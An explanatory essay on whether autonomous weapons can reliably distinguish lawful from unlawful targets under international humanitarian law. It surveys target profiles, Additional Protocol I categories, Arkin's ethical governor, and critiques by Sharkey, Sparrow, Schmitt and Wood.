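# Can autonomous weapons learn to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones?

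## What must an autonomous weapon tell apart, and when is a barrier fundamental?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by a human operator. Such weapons are older than modern artificial intelligence. In 1980, the United States Navy put into service the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that searches for, tracks and fires at incoming missiles without an operator's input. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) observes that armed forces have so far used systems like the Phalanx mainly against missiles and military aircraft, in places where civilians are mostly absent. He expects better sensors and machine learning to widen the range of targets and places.

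That widening matters because international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, lets attackers aim only at combatants, civilians who are directly taking part in the fighting, and military objectives. This rule is called distinction. A weapon that chose its own targets in a town would need a technical counterpart, target discrimination, which is the capacity to tell lawful targets from everything else. Some people think engineers can build this capacity step by step, while others think there is an obstacle that no engineering will remove.

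### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The usual starting point is the definition of an autonomous weapon in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version covers any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." A weapon that a supervisor can override still counts if it needs no further input to fire. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treat this as the standard view and point out that it includes missile interceptors and even landmines, and that it does not require artificial intelligence.

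States have looked for common wording in a Group of Governmental Experts, which meets in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group's draft of 5 June 2026 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without its operator intervening. A weapon can still meet this definition if a person decides in advance what type of target it should look for, but not if the person chooses the specific target or group of targets. According to an automatic UN transcript of a session on 4 September, the chair explained that a particular formation the attackers have identified themselves is a specific group, while a class of objects within which the machine finds individual targets itself is not.

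The group adopted its final report by consensus that day, as the chair later told a preparatory committee, according to another United Nations transcript. The final wording, as quoted by Lundgren and Wood, adds that the system can engage a target in a way that results in loss of life. It is a non-binding working description. The review conference that followed produced no binding rules, but nations agreed to work on a possible accord by 2028, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

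### Target profiles

A 2019 paper by Article 36, a British non-profit concerned with weapons policy, divides what happens between activation and firing into three stages: sensors produce data about the surroundings, an analysis compares the data with stored conditions, and the weapon applies force if the conditions are met. The stored conditions make up the target profile, which is the set of sensor features that the weapon treats as indicating a target. A person using a target profile chooses only what the weapon should strike, and the place and time depend on what the sensors detect, whereas a person using a rifle or an ordinary bomb chooses where and when the force is applied.

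The features can be heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or radio emissions, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian body that promotes the law of war. A landmine has about the simplest profile possible. A common anti-personnel type goes off when something heavier than 10 kilograms presses on it. Its designers meant it for soldiers, but a child also weighs more than 10 kilograms. An anti-vehicle mine set to 150 kilograms has a narrower profile, but a school bus still fits it. Article 36 describes the general trade-off. A crude profile leads to force against things that nobody meant to hit (a misidentification), while a very narrow one passes over real targets whose readings are slightly off (a miss).

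More elaborate weapons keep the same structure. The Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area in search of air-defence radars, compares each radar emission it detects with a library of hostile signatures, dives on a match, and aborts if the radar stops emitting. Its operators don't need to know in advance where any radar is. Sari contrasts it with a weapon modelled on the Israeli SPICE-250 bomb, which compares camera images with the learned appearance of a target type. He imagines sending such a weapon to search an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns. The Harpy detects the hostile radar emission that makes its target a target, whereas the image-matching weapon uses learned features as proxies for the legally relevant ones, so its reliability depends on how closely the two correspond.

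The ICRC divides an autonomous weapon's performance into four parts: whether the target profile fits the legal definition of a military objective, whether the sensor accurately detects the needed information, whether the software and trigger work, and whether the strike lands where it should. The last is an old problem in gunnery. The dispute about target discrimination concerns the first three, starting with the legal definition the profile must fit.

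### The legal categories

The categories come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Some military powers, including the United States and Turkey, have not joined it, but the basic rule of distinction, which Article 48 sets out, binds them as customary law. Article 43 defines combatants as the members of a warring party's armed forces, except medical staff and chaplains. Article 50(1) defines a civilian as anyone who belongs neither to the armed forces nor to the few other groups of fighters that the law treats like them. Article 52(1) defines a civilian object as anything that is not a military objective.

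No list of features makes somebody a civilian, so a civilian detector would have nothing in particular to detect. The designer has to start from the lawful targets and treat everyone and everything else as off limits, including people and things that nobody anticipated during development.

Two further rules make exceptions to the distinction between civilian and combatant. Under Article 51(3), civilians lose their protection for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities. Soldiers may attack a farmer while he lays a mine in the road, but they may not attack him a month later, when he has given up fighting and returned to his field. Article 41 protects a combatant who is *hors de combat*, "out of the fight", because the enemy has captured him, because he has clearly shown that he is surrendering, or because wounds or sickness have left him unable to defend himself. He loses this protection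 if he commits a hostile act or tries to escape.

Article 52(2) sets a two-part test for whether an object is a military objective. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank or a missile meets the first part by its nature. A school meets it by use when troops move in, and stops meeting it when they leave and the army has no further plans for the building. Even a tank must also meet the second part, and a gutted tank displayed in a town square does not, because destroying it would give an attacker no military advantage.

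Article 50(1) requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. Article 52(3) creates a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. Neither article specifies how much doubt is enough, and Sari's survey shows that official positions vary widely. Under the ICRC's commentary on the treaty, planners should seek more information even when the doubt is slight, which many lawyers dismiss as unrealistic. Under the British manual, the presumption applies only when the doubt is substantial. Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not a lawful one, France and Spain want reasonable certainty, and the United States asks for an honest, good-faith belief based on more than speculation. Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for one fixed threshold, because the certainty required should vary with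 the military advantage at stake and the danger of misidentification.

A machine still needs a threshold, the degree of match at which it will fire. The Norwegian test would allow an attack at 51 per cent if read purely as a probability, while "reasonable certainty" has no figure attached. The treaty doesn't specify a threshold, so whoever sets the machine's has to choose one.

### Four things in one street

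The categories require quite different abilities from a machine. For example, a street might contain a tank at the crossroads, a man in jeans walking past it with a rifle, a wounded soldier in uniform lying against a wall, and a lorry with a covered load parked at the kerb.

The tank is the easiest case, because its shape, heat and engine noise show what makes it a target. The weapon must still identify it correctly. As Sari puts it, knowing that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets as a class does not establish whether the object on the sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry. But that is a problem of recognition, and in principle sensors can detect the evidence needed.

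A good camera can detect the rifle carried by the man in jeans, but this does little to establish whether he is a lawful target. He may be an enemy soldier out of uniform, a civilian on his way to join an attack, a policeman, or a shopkeeper afraid of looters. Soldiers may fire on the first two, but the other two have done nothing to lose their protection. To distinguish between them, the machine has to interpret what he is doing, and on whose behalf, over time and in context. Whether soldiers may fire on him may also change when he puts the rifle down.

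A wounded soldier still matches any profile of an enemy combatant, because he is one. Whether he is protected depends on how badly the wound has disabled him. A soldier who keeps firing while bleeding from his side is still a lawful target, but one who has passed out is not. A profile built from uniforms, helmets and weapons would pick out both.

Whether the lorry is a military objective depends on its use. It may well be one if it is taking shells to an artillery battery, but not if it is taking flour to a bakery. The camera cannot see which it is carrying because the cargo is under a tarpaulin.

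Because of differences like these, the ICRC would limit autonomous weapons to targets whose legal status is likely to stay the same between activation and strike. In its view, this leaves objects that are military by nature and rules out attacks on people, because human movement and behaviour in war can combine in endless ways. An ICRC working paper (2026) therefore recommends that a future treaty ban autonomous weapons that target humans and restrict the rest to military objectives by nature. Whether the difficulty with the other three cases in the street is permanent depends on what kind of difficulty it is.

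### Five kinds of barrier

People who say that a machine will never manage distinction can mean at least five things, and evidence about one may be irrelevant to another. A barrier is fundamental here if no amount of engineering, data or computing power could remove it. It might prevent a reliable system from existing, or it might prevent anyone from knowing that a given system is reliable.

A barrier would be logical, and so clearly fundamental, if no procedure could give the right answer even with every relevant fact. That might happen if a legal category had no settled boundary. Two careful lawyers who agreed on all the facts could then reach opposite verdicts without either being mistaken, and there would be no right answer for a machine to compute. The ICRC leans toward this view when it says that the definitions of combatant and military objective "resist being entirely reduced to a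 quantitative formula". But "entirely" allows that much of each definition could be reduced to one, and a system can learn from examples a pattern that nobody has managed to write as a formula.

The lorry illustrates an informational barrier, which arises when the sensors cannot receive the information needed to tell whether a target is lawful. Suppose that 100 lorries produce exactly the same image and that 30 of them carry shells. A procedure that uses only the image cannot separate the 30 from the 70. If it always fires, it misidentifies 70 lorries, and if it never fires, it misses 30. In general, if a share *p* of the cases that produce identical readings are lawful targets, no rule can have an expected error rate below the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, however fast the computer.

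Two things soften this result. First, the law of war forbids attacks on civilian lorries but does not require anyone to hit every military one, so a machine that holds fire when it cannot tell them apart is less useful but still obeys the rule. Second, the limit comes from relying on the image. A drone that had watched soldiers load the shells at the depot would have the missing information. An informational barrier is therefore fundamental only if no sensor that anyone could build and place would supply what is missing. An intention that a person has formed but not yet shown in any way is perhaps the best candidate, though it is not obvious how often the law depends on such an intention.

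An evidential barrier arises when a system is reliable but its makers cannot show that it is. For example, Lundgren and Wood remark in passing that systems able to learn and alter their own program while in use almost certainly cannot go through the testing required before an army may field a weapon. That barrier comes from a design choice, and developers can avoid it by freezing the program before deployment. A more general barrier would exist if the conditions of war were too varied, or the errors that matter too rare, for any test or proof to cover. If that were true of every design, the barrier to knowing whether a system is reliable would be fundamental, though reliable systems might still exist. In practice, this could rule out using such weapons as decisively as if no reliable system existed, since a commander has no good reason to trust an ability that nobody can confirm.

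Much of what stands in the way today is engineering that nobody has done yet. Sari judges it unrealistic for now that a weapon could carry out the whole targeting process by itself, from finding candidate targets to approving them. It would need onboard computing power close to that of an intelligence centre, a live connection to the wider intelligence picture, and an ability to weigh sources and context that current machine learning cannot reliably reproduce. The first two are engineering barriers, which can last for decades without being fundamental and could be overcome without any discovery about law or logic. The third may also be an engineering barrier, or it may be fundamental, and the present limits of machine learning are not enough to show which.

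The moral barrier concerns whether using an autonomous weapon is permissible, not whether the weapon can tell targets apart. On this view, letting a machine select people for attack would be wrong even if it never made a mistake, because a human being ought to make that decision. The ICRC holds a related legal view, that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that determination to a machine process. This helps explain why the ICRC demands targets with stable status. If only people may judge, and they can judge only before activation, they cannot take later changes into account. A machine that reassessed its target every second would partly address the worry about change, but it would not satisfy the demand for a human judge. Engineering cannot remove a moral barrier, so in one sense it is as fundamental as a barrier can be. But someone who fully accepts it can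 still believe that machines will learn to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones better than soldiers do.

### Verifying a target and verifying a system

The word "verification" has two meanings in this debate, and they are easy to confuse. Target verification is a legal duty. Under Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, the people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to check that their target is a military objective and that the treaty does not otherwise forbid attacking it. Sari reads this duty as applying to the particular person or object targeted, and he and the ICRC disagree about how much of it an operator can fulfil before activating an autonomous weapon. System verification is the technical task of showing, by test or proof, that a weapon system behaves as required across the conditions in which an army will use it.

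The legal standard for a commander also differs from the standard for a reliable weapon. The diplomats who drafted Article 57 rejected wording that would have required attackers to *ensure* that their targets were military objectives. They thought this unrealistic, and instead required attackers to do everything feasible to check. A commander who did so and still struck a civilian bus may therefore have met the duty, but the strike would count as an error in any assessment of the weapon's reliability.

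A weapon's good test results also don't establish the status of a particular object it flags. Suppose tests have correctly shown that a weapon recognises 99 out of 100 tanks and wrongly flags 1 in 100 other vehicles. In a town with one tank among 1,000 vehicles, it will flag, on average, about ten other vehicles along with the tank. Any vehicle it flags is therefore about ten times more likely to be something else than to be a tank.

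## Why do some hold that no fundamental barrier exists?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, sees "no fundamental scientific barriers" to building robots that behave better in war than people do. He also expects this to come "not soon and not easily". Arkin directed a robotics laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and the US Army paid for some of his work on armed robots. His argument has four premises:

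1. Soldiers break the law of war often enough to make the human record a low bar.
2. A robot clears the bar if it complies with IHL better than soldiers would, without doing the mission worse. It does not have to be perfect or to have a human's full moral faculties.
3. Robots can lack several of the weaknesses that lead soldiers to break the law, and they can have better sensors and faster processing.
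4. The problems that remain are technological, and research can solve them, at least for narrow missions.

Arkin concludes that robots can eventually outperform soldiers in obeying the law, and that armies may then have a moral duty to use them. In *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how*, Arkin (2020) supports a moratorium until autonomous weapons have shown a humanitarian benefit, and accepts a ban if they do not reduce harm to civilians.

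Arkin (2015) defines narrow missions as ones where the robot needs moral standards only for the situations its designers had in mind. His examples are clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding the perimeter of a demilitarised zone. He would keep the robots out of counterinsurgencies and introduce them gradually, alongside soldiers.

The argument depends most on the fourth premise, and Arkin acknowledges that target discrimination in the field and recognition of people who are *hors de combat* remain profound, unresolved challenges. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, a 2010 article, he also lists the challenge of translating treaties into a form that machines can use, and says it is too early to tell whether the venture will succeed. He is optimistic partly because people have built machines that were once said to be impossible, and he cites supersonic aircraft,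 space stations, submarines and self-driving cars.

Listing machines that engineers managed to build is a fair answer to anyone who merely asserts that a weapon cannot learn to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. But such a list omits the failures, such as the perpetual motion machine. An engineer who sees no barrier has also not shown that none exists, particularly if the barrier lies outside engineering, in the wording of a legal category or in facts that no sensor can detect.

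Arkin's conclusion is also about moral behaviour as a whole, not only target discrimination. Suppose soldiers in some operation wrongly kill ten civilians, six out of anger and four whom they mistake for fighters. A robot that never acts in anger but mistakes seven civilians for fighters would kill fewer civilians, even though it is worse at telling civilians from fighters. So Arkin could be right that robots will outperform soldiers, even if they never match soldiers at distinction.

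### Why a robot might do better

Arkin expects robots to do better, first, because a robot does not need to defend itself. Suppose one in 50 cars that fail to stop at a checkpoint carries a bomb. A frightened soldier who fires at all of them hits 49 harmless cars for every bomber. A robot can let the car come close enough to show whether the driver is attacking or just lost, and if the guess is wrong, the army loses a machine. Waiting makes the weapon more cautious and may also give it information it lacked at a distance. The advantage shrinks when the robot is guarding people, since they are in danger while it waits.

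He also expects robots to carry sensors that soldiers lack, such as through-wall radar, microphones, and instruments that detect ground vibrations. These would help more with detecting a man behind a wall than with determining whose side he is on.

Both of these reasons also support using remotely controlled robots, since an operator in a distant control room does not fear for his life either and can look at the same radar. Arkin would answer that distance has not solved the problem, because crews have misused armed drones while a human was directly in charge, and because killing from far away can numb the person who does it. His other reasons address this problem, as they concern the human mind itself.

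One reason is that designers can build robots without the emotions that cloud soldiers' judgement. Arkin lists revenge after heavy losses, frustration, and pleasure in the power to kill among the causes of war crimes, and a machine has none of these. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, objects to the way such claims are put. He points out that a landmine and his washing machine aren't afraid either. The absence of fear removes one source of wrongful killing, but it doesn't help a machine recognise a civilian.

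Arkin also thinks that robots can avoid what psychologists call scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress make new facts fit what they already believe and ignore the ones that don't fit. This is closer to target discrimination, because it is a failure to update on evidence. Arkin claims only that robots "need not" have this fault. A program that settled on a classification early and gave too little weight to later readings would have much the same fault, so its designers have to prevent this.

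A further reason is that, before firing, a computer can combine reports from many sensors and intelligence sources faster than any person could. Whether this helps depends on the reports. If ten reports all trace back to one mistaken informant, combining them gives the machine no better information than a soldier would get from the informant directly.

Arkin suggests that robots working alongside soldiers could watch for and report violations by all sides, and that their presence alone might deter some violations. He may be right, but an unarmed robot with a camera could do this too.

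### The ethical governor

Arkin's laboratory designed software, the ethical governor, to keep an armed robot within the law. It takes its name from the device that kept steam engines within a safe speed. The governor sits between the part of the robot that proposes actions and the part that carries them out, and it can veto any use of lethal force. It works roughly as follows:

1. The robot's control software proposes to fire at a target.
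2. The perception system assigns the target a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, together with a measure of certainty, λ. Before the mission, operators have set a threshold, τ, for each class.
3. The governor turns this information, along with maps and intelligence, into logical statements, for instance that the target is inside a zone where firing is permitted, or that it is near a hospital.
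4. It compares the statements with a list of prohibitions. Some come from the law of war and stay the same from mission to mission, and others come from the rules of engagement, the instructions that tell a particular force when it may fire. If any prohibition applies, the governor blocks the shot.
5. It looks for an obligation, a rule of engagement that requires force in these circumstances. If it finds none, it also blocks the shot.
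6. It goes through the available weapons and the positions from which the robot could release them, and picks the combination with the least expected destruction. If even that is too much for the military value of the target, it moves to a less effective weapon, and it gives up when there are none left.

With prohibitions F₁ to Fₘ and obligations O₁ to Oₙ, the robot gets as far as choosing a weapon only if

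λ ≥ τ, every F is false, and at least one O is true.

This makes holding fire the default. Even when no prohibition applies, the weapon may not fire unless a rule requires it to. The last step is an attempt to apply proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage.

The laboratory built a prototype and ran it in a simulator. One scenario, from Arkin's 2009 book, reappears in later work funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, describes an uncrewed aircraft that is allowed to attack enemy convoys inside certain zones. It finds a convoy with a hospital just to the west, an apartment building to the north and a lone taxi to the south. The control software tries to attack, and the governor has to decide whether to allow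 the attack and, if so, how it may be carried out.

By this point, however, the aircraft has already identified the convoy as an enemy one. The scenario tests how the software reasons about prohibitions and the danger to bystanders, but not whether an aircraft could tell the convoy from a line of delivery lorries. Arkin's team acknowledged that accurate target discrimination was a major assumption of the work. The governor's handling of surrender has the same gap. Under its instructions, the robot should treat a target who has surrendered or is wounded as a noncombatant and tell friendly forces to take him prisoner, but nothing in the governor itself determines whether he has surrendered.

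Sharkey bases his criticism on this. He calls the governor a "back-end system" that depends entirely on information from other systems, which others have yet to develop. It has no sensors of its own, so it cannot distinguish between a baby and a wounded soldier, or "a granny in a wheelchair and a ...". He is responding to the lawyers Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, who had cited Arkin as an example of a roboticist working on algorithms for distinction and proportionality. In Sharkey's view, Arkin was researching neither and had only suggested that machines would one day be able to solve both problems.

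Sharkey overstates the case in places. For example, he says the governor has no inference engine, but the prototype did contain a logic interpreter that drew conclusions from the statements it received. The prototype also did some work on proportionality by choosing the least destructive way to make a strike, though Sharkey would call this the easy part and deciding whether to strike at all the hard part. I think his criticism is right about distinction. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and the perception system identifies a man with a folded umbrella as a combatant with a rifle, with a certainty of 0.95. If the rules call for firing on armed combatants in that area and nothing protected is nearby, the governor will permit the shot.

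The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect*, doubts that the governor would work even with perfect information. He thinks it treats ethics as a set of clear rules with a clear order of priority, whereas philosophers still disagree about what the rules are. Judging whether a killing is murder requires applying concepts such as intention, rights and justice, which he expects computers to be unable to do for the foreseeable future. This is a stronger objection to an ethical robot than to a lawful one. A machine does not need to understand why murder is evil to follow the rule against shelling a hospital, although other legal rules do require judgement about context.

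Arkin has also proposed letting a human operator watch the robot's reasoning and step in when it goes wrong, and others have suggested that the robot could ask for help when it is unsure. Sparrow replies that this gives up the speed and independence that armies want from such weapons. He adds that a machine that cannot make a judgement reliably cannot be trusted to recognise when its judgement is unreliable. This second point does not seem right as a general rule, since a person who cannot identify someone in a photograph can often tell that the photograph is too blurred. But the worry is real for errors that a system makes with high confidence, because it would not ask for help in those cases.

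In the DARPA-funded work, Arkin and colleagues propose to measure compliance by simulating many variants of a mission and scoring the weapon. A score of 0 means the proposed use is illegal, 1 means it meets the legal minimum, and higher scores mean it exceeds that minimum. It is less clear whether the US military planned to use the governor itself. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that researchers who hand in such a project get "little or no feedback".

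### What the human brain shows

A more general argument does not depend on any particular design. Soldiers sometimes tell combatants from civilians correctly, using their brains and senses, which are physical systems. So no law of nature prevents a physical system from doing the task. If engineers could build a machine that did everything relevant that a soldier's brain does, it could do the task too.

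Arkin comes close to saying that no fundamental barrier exists when he addresses other artificial intelligence researchers. If they all declared that machines could never exceed human morality, even in narrow battlefield situations where humans are often at their worst, he would take them to be saying that artificial intelligence in general is unattainable. That claim would conflict with the aims of researchers who have made it their goal.

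The argument has some force against critics who rest their case on the limits of computation. Sharkey suspects that discrimination at a human level "may be computationally intractable", meaning that it would need an impractical amount of computing. But a human brain does it with a limited number of cells and limited energy. Anyone who thinks that no machine could do the same has to explain what the brain does that a machine cannot. Sharkey doesn't go that far. He says in a footnote that, as a scientist, he cannot exclude some unexpected event that would change his mind, but he is firm that nobody can rely on such an event now. Sparrow, too, often limits his objections to machines "short of" human-level general intelligence. He finds it hard to imagine such a machine recognising a gravely wounded soldier who has had no chance to surrender. If he is right, the obstacle is very large but not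 fundamental in the sense used here.

The existence argument shows only that a machine could learn to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. It does not establish whether engineers will build one, or when. People could always see from birds that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but that did not show them how to build an aeroplane.

The human brain shows only that performance up to the level of brains is possible. Arkin claims that machines can do *better* than soldiers, and that claim depends on his other reasons, about fear, sensors and speed. Someone could accept that artificial intelligence is possible and still deny that machines will beat soldiers at this task, because greater intelligence doesn't let an observer see what is under the cover on a lorry.

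The argument also depends on the assumption that the soldier and the machine have the same information. A soldier on patrol may have spoken to the shopkeeper the day before and may understand what people in the street are shouting. A drone with as much computing power as a brain would have none of this information unless somebody supplied it. Where a legal category has no settled boundary, the soldier's choice shows only that he made a decision, which a machine can also do, not that there was a right answer.

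Even if a machine perfectly copied a good soldier's abilities, it would still be unclear how anyone could know that it had. Armies trust soldiers partly because they have long experience with people, who tend to fail in familiar ways. A machine might perform as well as a soldier but fail in ways that nobody had thought to look for.

### Weapons that do not have to distinguish

Lawyers who reject a ban on autonomous weapons often argue that its supporters are asking for the wrong thing. In November 2012, the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which claimed that fully autonomous weapons could not meet the requirements of international humanitarian law (IHL) and called for a ban. The international lawyer Michael Schmitt replied a few months later in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: A Reply to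 the Critics* (2013). The paper accuses Human Rights Watch of blurring the line between a weapon that is unlawful in itself and the unlawful use of a lawful weapon.

Schmitt compares autonomous weapons to the Scud missile, which Iraq fired in the Gulf War of 1990–91. The Scud was too inaccurate to hit a military target in a city reliably, so firing it at cities was unlawful. But an army could lawfully use it against troops in the open desert, so the missile itself was not an unlawful weapon. Similarly, he argues, an autonomous weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from combatants at all may still be lawful if there are places where it can be used without endangering civilians, such as against a tank formation in a remote desert or from warships on the high seas, far from shipping routes.

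Schmitt himself states a limit to this argument. If an army intends to use an autonomous weapon against people in towns, the weapon must have sensors and software good enough to tell civilians from combatants, or it is unlawful as such. A weapon without that capacity needs some other restriction, such as a short range or a time limit, to keep it away from civilians. Schmitt's distinction between weapons and uses therefore does not settle whether a machine can tell if the man in jeans with a rifle is a lawful target.

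He thinks a machine could, in theory, be given a numerical version of the legal rule that forbids an attack when there is enough doubt to make a reasonable attacker hesitate. The machine would lower its estimated likelihood that a target is lawful if sensor data suggested a child, and raise it if the data showed the person launching a missile. He calls these examples overly simple, and says that choosing the level of doubt at which the machine should hold fire is more problematic, since more doubt is tolerable in the middle of a battle than in a quiet area. Humans would have to set that level. He outlines a possible design, but does not show that the machine's estimates would be right.

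Schmitt also argues that the critics hold machines to a stricter standard than weapons under human control. Human Rights Watch worried that enemies would fool the machines by hiding their weapons, but fighters have disguised themselves as civilians for centuries, and rifles remain lawful even though this deceives the soldiers who use them. The organisation also worried that machines cannot read a person's intentions, but pilots routinely attack targets beyond visual range, where they cannot read intentions either.

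*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood, 2026) makes a similar argument about more recent weapons. Nathan Wood, who works on military ethics at the Hamburg University of Technology, argues that distinction governs attacks, and that weapons never "satisfy" it on their own. A bomb cannot distinguish anything, and the law does not require it to. The people who use it must direct it at a military target, take precautions and avoid excessive harm. People who use an autonomous weapon should likewise ask what it does reliably, what it does badly, and who will be near it.

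Wood thinks that in a war between regular armies, distinction is largely a matter of recognising tanks, aircraft and uniforms. The treaty requires a person who is surrendering to express that intention *clearly*, so the attacker does not have to guess at it. It protects the wounded who "should be recognized" as *hors de combat*, and what an attacker should recognise depends on the information available. An infantryman clearing a trench can see and hear that an enemy is helpless, while the pilot of a fast aircraft often can't, so the law requires less of the pilot. Wood links this to the Rendulic rule, named after a German general tried after the Second World War, under which courts judge a commander on the information reasonably available at the time.

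Wood admits that when fighters wear no uniforms and nobody is fighting, it will often be practically impossible for an autonomous weapon to tell them from civilians, but he adds that soldiers can't do it either. Both should hold fire until someone takes a direct part in hostilities, for instance by aiming a gun at troops. Some kinds of participation, such as acting as a lookout or calling in mortar fire by phone, are hard to detect, and a cautious program would treat these people as civilians until it had conclusive evidence.

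This is a good answer to the view that a single misidentification makes a weapon unlawful. It also makes the technical requirement easier to meet, because a weapon may comply by staying out of situations it cannot handle. A critic might object that asking less of an attacker with poor information rewards armies for sending weapons with poor sensors. The duty to take precautions partly counters this incentive. As Schmitt reads it, an army may not use an autonomous weapon on its own if another available sensor would measurably improve identification and is militarily feasible to use.

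Wood imagines an enemy command centre in a city, usually with five to ten civilians inside. The attacker can drop a guided bomb, which would kill everyone, or send in a small autonomous drone with a gun. The drone recognises uniforms well and weapons moderately well. It would probably kill three to five civilians because it mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Wood stipulates that up to 20 civilian deaths would be proportionate, given the building's importance. He concludes that using the drone is lawful, and that choosing the bomb instead would be illegal because the drone does less harm.

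One objection to comparing the drone with a bomb is that the bomb kills the cleaners as bystanders, while the drone aims at them. Wood replies that only people carry out attacks in the legal sense. The drone executes a process, and the commander has directed it at the command centre, a military objective. That reply depends on treating the building as the only target. Sari reads the duty of target verification as applying to the particular person or object targeted. If each person the drone shoots is a separate target, nobody has checked whether the cleaner was a lawful one, and the comparison fails.

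The example also assumes that the commander knows the drone's error rate. He expects three to five mistaken killings, and can weigh them against the alternative, because somebody has measured how the drone behaves around cleaners with mops. Wood says his conclusion holds only if the systems are reliable and commanders can make defensible predictions about them. If he is right, a weapon's imperfection does not by itself make its use unlawful, but lawful use depends heavily on whether anyone can know its error rate.

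### How bad are soldiers at this?

Arkin's argument depends on soldiers performing poorly, and his main evidence is a survey of American soldiers and Marines in Iraq, which the US Army's Surgeon General reported in 2006. About 10 per cent of those surveyed reported mistreating noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 17 per cent of the two groups combined agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. Those with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels.

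These disturbing numbers measure attitudes and mistreatment, and soldiers who mistreat civilians usually know that they are civilians. The survey supports Arkin's claim that anger leads to abuse, but it doesn't estimate how often soldiers mistake civilians for fighters. The figures he quotes from a study of Vietnam veterans have a similar problem. All the men in heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8 per cent of those in light combat had witnessed atrocities or had committed or abetted the murder of noncombatants. These figures combine witnesses with those who took part, and they also count crimes rather than cases of mistaken identity.

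Arkin and Schmitt both cite the USS *Vincennes* as an example of human error. In 1988, the crew of this American warship shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was attacking them, killing all 290 people on board. Schmitt points out that the ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, while the crew thought it was descending towards them. He also cites a 1994 case in which American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawks. The pilots mistook them for Iraqi helicopters even after flying past for a close look.

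The crew of the *Vincennes* failed to use correct information, though an autonomous system might also have fired. The ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but military aircraft climb too, and the ship's equipment had not established that this one was an airliner. The Black Hawk case shows that people can misidentify a target even when they can see it. Neither case shows how often such errors happen.

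Soldiers' error rate is hard to calculate because it requires knowing how many times they had to decide whether someone was a lawful target, including the times they rightly did nothing. Armies investigate some of the shootings that go wrong, but a soldier who looks at a farmer and walks on usually leaves no record. A fair comparison with machines would also require similar conditions. Comparing a machine's errors in targeting tanks in a desert with soldiers' errors in a crowded town would favour the machine for reasons unrelated to its abilities.

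Even a fair error rate would not determine how many civilians are at risk. If a machine makes half as many mistakes per decision as soldiers do, but the army uses it for four times as many decisions, it will make twice as many mistakes as the soldiers did.

### Better than soldiers, or good enough?

Arkin has long argued that autonomous weapons should be accepted if they cause fewer noncombatant casualties than soldiers do. That threshold alone would be too easy to meet, because a robot that never fired would pass. He therefore also wants the weapon, ideally, to carry out the mission as well as soldiers would. Together the two requirements are demanding, but they become easier to meet the worse the soldiers perform.

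The legal test is whether the person attacking acted reasonably. Schmitt says that the law doesn't require perfection from humans or machines. But a commander who performs better than average may still break the law if he ignored a warning that he could easily have checked. The test applies to a decision and the information behind it, so it doesn't convert directly into a number of permitted errors for a machine. Still, a commander who sends out a weapon that he knows to be unreliable among civilians would find it hard to defend that decision as reasonable.

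The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who favour regulating such weapons over banning them, are associated with the idea of a tolerable error rate. Engineers apply a similar standard to brakes and bridges, which they design to fail rarely enough for the purpose because they can't guarantee that they will never fail. With a fixed rate, an army couldn't justify a less accurate robot by pointing to its undisciplined soldiers. If the tolerable rate were one misidentification in 1,000 engagements, a robot that made two would fail even if soldiers made five. But somebody would have to choose the rate and decide whether it should be the same for a weapon that hunts submarines as for one used near a market. Civilians near the fighting might also object to bearing a risk that others have called tolerable.

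Sparrow objects to judging the weapons by comparison with soldiers. He suggests that the right standard for protecting civilians from deliberate or negligent attack may be perfection. A soldier who deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse himself by saying that others typically kill three. It is reasonable to expect full compliance from soldiers, even if they seldom achieve it, because they have the power and freedom to comply. If a machine is expected to violate the rules, deploying it because it will do so less often than soldiers makes sense only if the number of civilian deaths is all that matters. Many people who think about the ethics of war reject this consequentialist view, which judges acts by their results alone.

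Sparrow considers a version of the argument that appeals to consent. Some civilians in the tribal areas of Pakistan reportedly preferred drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which were more destructive. Civilians might prefer autonomous weapons to frightened soldiers for the same reason. Sparrow thinks this proves little, because people who must choose between two dangers in a war they did not start are not consenting freely.

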